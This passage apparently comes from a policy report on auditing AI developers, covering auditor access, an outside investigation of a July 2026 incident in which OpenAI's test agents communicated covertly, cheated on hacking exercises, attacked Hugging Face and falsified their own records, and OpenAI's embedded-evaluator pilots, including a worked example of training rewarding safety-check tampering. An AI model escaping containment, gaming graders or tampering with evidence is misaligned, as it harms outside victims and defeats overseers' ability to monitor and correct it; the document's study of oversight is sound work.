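Limiting auditors to queries would not eliminate the risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders have used ordinary API access to extract training data and to train imitations of a model. Companies already accept that risk with their customers, and they usually know much less about a customer than they would about an auditor.

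Some objections to giving auditors more access go beyond protecting secrets. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The later experiments suggest that input-output testing is often enough to check a narrow prediction model or a fairness gap, but not to detect falsified evidence.

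As a compromise, auditors could run white-box tests without holding the weights. The company could provide an API that runs approved analyses on the company's servers. Or it could give auditors a mock version of the model for developing their tests, which the company would then run on the real one. Casper and colleagues warn that such a system is hard to design, because someone might be able to reconstruct the weights from the answers to enough apparently harmless requests.

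The lie-detection experiment suggests that auditors may not always need to see much. Goyal and colleagues' probes received only a hidden layer's average over the whole reply, compressed to 256 numbers, whereas the full layer has 8,192 in the largest models. A developer might be willing to release summaries like these even if it would never hand over the weights.

For deeper work, auditors can go to the company's premises and use its computers. The usual precedent is nuclear inspection. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving a company's own specialists temporary accounts in a clean room, and an AI company could do the same for auditors. Confidentiality agreements would cover what the auditors remember. To protect customers' privacy, the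 company could remove names from a sample of conversations, or let auditors search the records and see only the totals.

Casper and colleagues think such precautions could reduce the risk of a leak to about the level posed by a developer's own employees. That is plausible, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another, and those researchers bring what they know. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to control how auditors see the weights, but a poor reason to deny them access. It is no reason to withhold the version of the model that the auditors tested.

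On-site access also takes up staff time, and companies may keep audits short to avoid delaying a release. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Full access to the weights would be of limited use to a team without time to study them.

The company owns the building and the computers, so it can control which notes the auditors take away. Before they start, auditors should get a written agreement on what they may examine, how long they will have and which findings they may publish without the company's approval.

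## The investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when about 1,200 agents, which it had meant to keep isolated, found a way to communicate with one another. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself.) About 700 of the agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI realised four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

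On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined them on contract, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August and describes their working conditions in enough detail for readers to judge the inquiry as an audit.

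### The agreement

OpenAI and the investigators planned two days of work on the company's premises, but the investigators spent six days there over three visits and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave the team free use of its models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, which is as much as some entire audits cost at the lowest of the four assurance levels described earlier.

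The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

METR had already proposed questions much like the first six for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh and had an interest in the answer, because a flawed test is a less alarming explanation than a flawed model. The question was still fair, because the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises whose makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent are impossible to solve as intended. Wijk and colleagues concluded that impossible exercises led agents to look for ways to cheat.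 OpenAI's own figures support this. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The list of excluded subjects was at least as important:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate;
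- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it;
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, and the period after 13 July, when they broke further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. That makes sense for investigating what the agents did to Hugging Face, but less sense for investigating why nobody at OpenAI stopped them. In effect, the agreement excluded the company's own conduct from the outside investigation.

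### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day of the first visit, all 1.2 million entries from the main board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

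OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can help explain how an attack happened, but it cannot be used to estimate how many other agents saw the message board and did not take part. A search for known signs may also miss steps the searcher does not yet know about. In their first draft, the investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions.

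On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data. They were willing to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap in their report, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take too long.

During the second visit, the investigators measured how complete the set of transcripts was. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. A nearly complete set would have included the senders of almost all 15, but the investigators could find only three.

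Three out of 15 messages is 20 per cent, but with such a small sample the true share could plausibly have been from about 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated the share at roughly 30 per cent. The investigators had therefore spent two visits analysing transcripts that left out most of the activity they were supposed to explain.

OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts. They already had some of these, so their total came to about 1,300. This time OpenAI's set included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board, whether or not the agent had attacked anyone. The investigators traced another 100 random messages and identified the likely author of 99, including the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases. A result this good would have had less than a 5 per cent chance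 of occurring if agents whose transcripts were missing had written more than about 5 per cent of the messages. Many of the transcripts they did have contained gaps, however, so the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

With the fuller evidence, the investigators could now report that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. They also learned that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, which an earlier search had missed. And they corrected their reading of "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the messages. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name and usually referred to the agent that organised much of the work.

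If the investigation had lasted only the two days originally planned, the investigators would have had none of this. They had no legal means of getting more data, but they were free to publish that their data was incomplete. That may have been their best leverage, because an outside report that admitted a large gap in its data would have done OpenAI little good.

The test compared the transcripts with the main message board, so it could not show how much the agents had communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages sent through the same internal system. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen, but did not check it carefully. They also found that agents had exchanged some files through outside services.

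### Limits of the evidence

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This was understandable after an attack on another company, but it prevented the investigators from running experiments on the model. They could only read what the agents had written. The transcripts suggest that impossible exercises encouraged cheating. To measure by how much, the investigators would have needed access to the model in a secure environment, where they could have set it the same exercises with and without the impossible ones and counted how often it cheated.

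The investigators could request data from OpenAI, but they had no direct access to its infrastructure and so could not search for records that nobody had mentioned. They had to accept OpenAI's word on some points, including its statement that the transcripts were unredacted. They saw no sign that this statement was false.

The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so to establish the order of events, the investigators had to estimate times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested this method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

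The investigation was also harder because some of the agents had tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained results that an agent had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, and reasoned that if agents had gone on to falsify records on a large scale, some moderately serious cases would probably have turned up too. But they acknowledged that the most successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

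The three investigators also had too much evidence to read themselves, since a single transcript could run to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident had run on the same model, so the investigators were relying on a model involved in the incident to sort the evidence.

Sol overlooked a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another Sol agent review the case, and it replied that the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board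 had approved the plan. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Sol's agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, but they didn't have time to read much of the resulting analysis for three of them. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

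Any bias in Sol's analysis would affect some findings more than others. People can check the messages and actions behind the main findings, which are that the agents communicated, cheated and attacked another company. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer, is much less secure. It depends on Sol having found few examples, and an analyst that sympathised with the agents could easily have missed some. Sol also found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human and that none did. A bias in the agents' favour would probably not have hidden such cases, so this unflattering result is somewhat more trustworthy.

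The investigators said they could not have covered so much material in the time they had without AI, and they are surely right. Using another developer's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, although OpenAI might have refused to let a competitor's model process its transcripts.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. The investigators' private report to the company quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI let them publish 30 of these quotations, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed certain figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property.

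To help readers judge the effect, the investigators state on the first page that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't see what is missing, but they learn whether the people who wrote the missing passages think it matters. The statement also gave OpenAI a reason to negotiate, because the investigators could have changed it if the company had removed something important and refused to let the text mention it. But they could vouch only for material they had seen, and only as far as it affected their answers to the seven questions.

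METR has worked under both stricter and looser terms. When it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, METR (2025) disclosed that a confidentiality agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR (2025) reported that the redactions were justified on balance. That gave readers more information than the Hugging Face statement does, because it addressed whether the company had good reasons for its deletions as well as whether it had marked them accurately.

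Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote to the Hugging Face report that they were aware their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They admit that this concern influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments.

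Few auditors are so frank about the pressures on them, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher without them. Refusing payment protected the investigators from one conflict of interest, but another remained because METR cannot investigate a company that stops inviting it.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. The report drew on the outside investigators' work, but they had not seen it and had no mandate to check it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of several of the subjects that the agreement excluded.

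OpenAI's account includes some damaging admissions. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The events that led to the attack on Hugging Face began the next day.

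OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. An outside investigator would want to know what the on-call team understood in June, who approved the restart and whether anyone objected. Wijk and colleagues could report that OpenAI had approved the restart, but their remit did not include judging that decision.

When OpenAI looked into the causes, it found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. The company promises tighter network restrictions, wider monitoring of agents' written reasoning, changes to training and clearer rules for handling incidents. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but a monitor that a company improves after an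 incident should do well on that incident, so an outsider could test the system on unfamiliar incidents.

OpenAI hired other outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they were assisting the company's lawyers rather than investigating on behalf of the public.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions, though it also mentions attempts to fool its graders. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, so that their cheating would pass as legitimate. Citing this evidence, Forlini (2026) called the attack "an elaborate cover up" in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The motive matters for prevention because a company can respond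 to theft by hiding the answers better, but if its agents conceal their cheating, it also has to question its monitoring.

The reports also seem to conflict on tampering. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The outside investigators found falsified results in about 7 per cent of their transcripts. Both statements could be true if the monitors use different records, or if OpenAI did not count small tests. Neither report settles this, which is unfortunate because OpenAI's plan relies heavily on monitoring. The investigators could have asked about it if they had seen the company's draft.

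Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the specific instructions it gave the agents. The outsiders describe them only in outline. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than the one Hugging Face released in July, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

### A short leash or a good precedent

In September, the *New York Times* covered the inquiry under the headline "After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash". Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told the paper that AI companies often ignore established safety practices from other industries. According to the AI Now Institute, she thinks AI companies could give inspectors access to their systems, since makers of nuclear and aircraft systems do so and also care about their intellectual property.

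Other incidents soon emerged that the investigation's narrow scope had left out. On 7 September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified the European Commission of an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) described further activity discovered by outside researchers, including close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. The agents made the edits between May and July to leave one another helpful links.

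Wijk and colleagues had said they were not examining whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, so these discoveries do not contradict their report. But readers could not learn from the report how often OpenAI's agents escape control.

The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent", and some of that praise was deserved. OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, gave them more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and let its researchers answer questions during a busy period. It raised the limit on their use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and twice invited them back when they reported gaps. The company did all this voluntarily. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it is "far from clear" that existing laws required OpenAI even to report the breach.

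On balance, the inquiry is a good precedent for sharing evidence but a poor one for setting scope. It produced findings that are missing from OpenAI's own report, and the investigators were unusually open about their doubts. But if other developers copied the whole arrangement, they could invite outsiders to study a misbehaving model without revealing management's decisions. OpenAI later let outside evaluators work inside the company for longer, in a pilot covered in the next section.

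A coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation supported by outside auditors, according to MacKenzie in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general began their own inquiry, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*. In an opinion piece covered by Common Dreams, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies.

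### How aviation does it

The usual model for such an agency is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft accidents in the United States. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them (Fortune, 2025). The table compares its investigations with the inquiry at OpenAI.

| | Inquiry at OpenAI | NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|
| **How it starts** | The company invites the investigators | The law requires immediate notice of an accident |
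| **Scope** | The company agrees the questions and chooses the dates | The board forms its own working groups on subjects such as engines, wreckage and crew |
| **Evidence** | Whatever the company agrees to supply | The board can demand evidence and witnesses by subpoena |
| **Publication** | The company can redact anything not already public | The board publishes its files, except for material that the law protects |
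| **Remedies** | Out of scope | The board recommends changes but cannot enforce them |

The subpoena power comes from Chapter 11 of Title 49 of the US Code. The same law allows special boards of inquiry and bars their public members from having a financial interest in any aviation company involved in the accident.

The NTSB has limits as a model. In *Fly By*, Featherston and Sterman describe doubts about its independence because it relies on outside help. Aircraft makers and airlines routinely lend it specialists, since they know their own machines best. This problem would probably be worse for an AI investigator, because so few people outside the developers understand frontier models. The NTSB also lacks enforcement powers. Wikipedia's article on the *National Transportation Safety Board* notes that the board regards recommendations as its main tool for preventing accidents, but it depends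 on others to carry them out.

The NTSB withholds some information too, because US law forbids it to release cockpit audio. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* reports that in May 2026 the board temporarily took down public documents from thousands of investigations, because people had used AI to reconstruct the audio of a fatal UPS crash from images in its files. An AI investigator would similarly have to withhold attack methods, personal data and some trade secrets. The important difference is that OpenAI decided what METR had to withhold, while the NTSB's restrictions were set by Congress.

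### What an investigation needs

Four requirements follow from the difficulties at OpenAI.

OpenAI erased the earlier message board from the live system when it replaced the compromised system on 6 July. The company reports that it preserved the old system's storage, so those messages may survive, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the change. OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

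Developers should copy the relevant records at the first serious alert and store the copy where no agent can write to it. The logs should record the time of every action. The model is also evidence, so developers should keep it and give investigators a secure way to run it.

OpenAI eventually shared data generously, but it first chose to let the inquiry proceed with an incomplete set, and it could have shared nothing more. It could also decline to answer the two members of Congress. A legal power to demand records would not make them quicker to assemble, but investigators would no longer depend on the company's goodwill and would have less reason to soften their language so that they are invited to investigate again.

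An investigator's power to obtain logs should extend to other companies. Hugging Face has its own logs of the attack, which neither OpenAI nor its agents' falsified records could distort. Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from both companies for some technical details. An investigator with both companies' original logs could compare them.

Investigators should set the scope of their own inquiries, because the immediate cause of an accident is often far removed from the decisions that allowed it. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane shortly after take-off. The NTSB traced the failure to missing bolts, and then to poor training and oversight at Boeing's factory and weak supervision by the aviation regulator. An inquiry limited to the flight itself would have missed the problems at the factory and the regulator. In OpenAI's case, the underlying causes were the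 training that rewarded cheating and the decision to resume testing in July. An investigator should be able to follow the evidence to both and choose the dates the inquiry covers accordingly.

A wide investigation does take longer and expose more secrets, and it could distract staff who are still containing the damage. One solution would be to publish a short factual account within weeks, as Wijk and colleagues did, and a fuller one on causes and management later.

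OpenAI's plan contains promises that an outsider could test. For example, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Investigators could return after six months, harmlessly imitate the July behaviour without warning the on-call team, and time the response. They could also check how many of the company's agents the monitors cover.

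## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, weeks after the attack. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, is an outsider who works inside a developer for a sustained period, with access to internal systems, and can examine a model while it is still being trained. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to take in evaluators from four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's team was not due to start until early December, so the terms are easier to judge for now than the results.

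### Why a test before release comes too late

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough.

Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before any launch. A model with the wrong goals might run unauthorised copies of itself on the company's machines, or tamper with the training of its successor. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a test before release would not have covered it.

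Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo Research cites METR's May 2026 frontier risk report on this point, one of the first reports to adopt the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. In June, OpenAI's on-call team received an alert and let the hacking test continue, a decision that testing the model would not have revealed.

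The third reason is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators who can see how a model behaves in training and in ordinary work inside the company depend less on tests it might recognise.

The contrast with earlier practice is slightly overstated. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of scheming, deception, hacking and other abilities. But Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside evaluators often had limited access, information and time. Even testing an early checkpoint shows only how a model behaves at one moment, not what its training rewarded.

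Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) develops the argument about training by considering "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. To escape detection in a final test, a scheming model would need to judge well when to scheme and reason in ways too obscure for people to follow. Apollo Research thinks warning signs may appear midway through training and fade before the end, though it says it is very uncertain about this.

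Much of a model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found some worrying evidence that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training goes on.

Developers examine their own training runs, but mostly to fix problems that make a model less useful. Apollo Research's impression is that the teams responsible are rushed and short of resources. They also can't easily convince anyone else of what they find, because the evidence is secret.

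Apollo Research wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But it acknowledges one weakness in its case. Outside evaluators might save a developer money by finding a broken grader early, but developers already have strong reasons to look for such faults and know their own systems better. Outside evaluators are therefore most needed for problems that developers have little incentive to look for.

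Embedding has a practical advantage too, because an audit that runs alongside training need not delay the launch.

### Confirming or refuting a claim

An evaluator with access to a whole company could easily spend months reading without reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a claim-based assessment, in which the developer states a safety claim and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks every frontier developer should be able to make. They concern "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors:

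1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. If it reasoned about subversion, someone would detect this.

As an example of the first claim, suppose the developer of Larch, the invented coding assistant, states that "training never rewarded Larch for tampering with a safety check". During training, Larch attempted each of 50,000 tasks eight times, for a total of 400,000 attempts. The grader gave each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then made the behaviour in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above the average for that task, and less likely if it scored below.

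The developer's claim is false. On one task, two of the eight attempts passed, one by solving the problem honestly and the other by tampering with a safety check. Both scored 0.75 above the average of 0.25, so training pushed Larch towards both.

It would be true of that task if the developer had discarded the tampering attempt before it could affect the model. So the evaluator needs the scores and the rules for discarding attempts as well as the transcripts. Apollo Research similarly says that real training data is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the developer compares at a time and what it does with the bad ones.

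Nobody can read 400,000 transcripts, so the evaluator has another AI model search them for tampering and reads those it flags. She also reads 3,000 of the rest, chosen at random. If she finds no tampering among the 3,000, the search could still have missed it in about one transcript in 1,000, or roughly 400 in all. She therefore can't confirm that training never rewarded tampering, though a single rewarded case would refute that claim. If she finds no such case, she can support only a narrower claim, such as "training rewarded tampering in fewer than one transcript in 1,000".

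She then tests checkpoints from different weeks. Larch tampers in 2 per cent of tests in week three, 6 per cent in week five and none in week eight. According to the developer's records, staff noticed some alarming reasoning in week six and added training examples with better reasoning. Larch may have stopped tampering, or it may have learned to reason in ways that look harmless.

Apollo Research considers this kind of correction a serious problem for auditors. Each correction can be sensible, but after enough of them, the company has in effect trained the model to produce reasoning that satisfies its monitors. That would weaken the fourth claim while seeming to strengthen the second. Apollo Research therefore wants developers to record what they noticed during training and how they responded. Those records would reveal fewer secrets than the training data, but nobody yet knows how much correction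 is too much.

The method usefully defines in advance what would count as failure, but developers may prefer to state claims they expect to pass. A fixed list like Apollo Research's reduces this problem, although its four claims cover only one kind of risk.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to pace frontier AI development, starting with embedded evaluators. He said evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI added within days that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

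On 22 September, OpenAI said that outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

Anthropic also said it would set up a programme of embedded evaluators. Outsiders can already learn things about Anthropic that matter to the public. In November, for example, METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its model development. That report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

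According to the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, the leaders who have called for embedded evaluators include Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. A public call commits a company to very little until it agrees with a particular evaluator on what that evaluator may see and publish.

### What OpenAI agreed with each evaluator

The first assessments at OpenAI focus on alignment and safeguards while models are being trained or used internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's list of what evaluators may receive, depending on their task, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible.

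A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will assess the four claims about subversion in two stages. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and training checkpoints, including unreleased ones, as well as relevant training data and records of the changes it made during training.

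Apollo Research plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Both will list questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and it considers this right essential.

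METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run. OpenAI chose the run, but METR may set its own priorities within it and adapt its searches as it goes. This improves on the Hugging Face inquiry, in which OpenAI initially selected the transcripts. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the company's monitoring.

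Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will examine the narrower question of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. They may read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more, and will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

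Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. It is hardly an audit, though it may well make the models safer.

### How the terms compare with the promises

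The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September, two months before OpenAI announced its terms. The letter sets five minimum conditions for credible embedded evaluation. The table compares them with OpenAI's main published terms.

| Condition in the letter | Terms at OpenAI | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence:** the developer does not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it; no fee depends on the findings; the evaluator has full editorial control | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, apart from redactions. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff. Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Partly |
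| **Range of views:** several expert organisations cover the priority risks and may report disagreements | Four organisations take part, but the first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards | Partly |
| **Transparency:** evaluators can speak freely to the board and publish findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions for a few specified reasons | Apollo Research and Transluce can disclose their limits. Transluce gives a board committee its full findings. OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information in Transluce's report | Partly |
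| **Protection from retaliation:** evaluators have reasonable protection from lawsuits, and funding they can rely on after an unflattering report | Transluce can appeal to executives and the board committee. The terms it lists include no protection from lawsuits | Mostly not |
| **Access:** evaluators see what senior staff doing similar risk assessments can see, and talk to staff one to one | Evaluators see selected models and records. Apollo Research can speak freely only with pre-approved employees | No |

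Access is the clearest shortfall. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

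If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could easily discourage the employees evaluators would most like to hear from. For example, an engineer who knows the company ignored a warning about a model may not want to raise it if OpenAI will learn of the conversation before it starts.

OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. It also said there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Even if that is true, it is less than Altman promised.

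"Employee-like" was vague because ordinary employees of a large company cannot see everything. The letter's wording is better because it compares evaluators specifically with senior staff who do similar risk assessments. An evaluator can then ask whether those staff have access to a particular database and, if so, why she does not.

Three of Transluce's leaders, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms that fall well short of it. This probably reflects evaluators' weak bargaining position more than their principles, because an evaluator who refuses limited access may get none.

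Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and the partners are credible, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling an accord with the White House and did not mention the pledge of 12 September.

### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people who knew about the discussions. The story came out a month after Altman and Amodei made promises that seemed to settle who would control the evaluators' reports.

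The companies worried most that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

Some of this caution is reasonable. Apollo Research itself distinguishes secrets that are valuable mainly in bulk, such as training data, from those that may fit into a sentence, such as a clever training method. A developer can protect training data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. An evaluator who has learned a training method can't unlearn it, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement.

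But both of the proposed measures could weaken the audit. Employees may not speak candidly to an evaluator while a colleague listens. One argument for using outsiders is that they can apply what they learn at one company to the next, and a rule against working at two companies at once could make that harder. The rule would do limited harm if it applied only to individuals, but far more if it applied to whole organisations, because the field has so few of them.

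Redactions are also difficult because, as a person with experience of the companies told Reuters, the information they most want to protect can be what readers need to judge a risk. In Larch's case, the rules for discarding bad attempts might be a valuable secret, but they determine whether training rewarded tampering. If the developer removed them from the report, the evaluator could still say that the claim was false, but nobody else could check her reasoning.

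Transluce accepted a broader restriction, which bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found behaviour like that of July's agents in such a model this winter, it would have no right to tell the public. It would give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This safeguard is useful if the committee is willing to act, but embedded evaluators are supposed to keep the public from having to rely on the company's own overseers.

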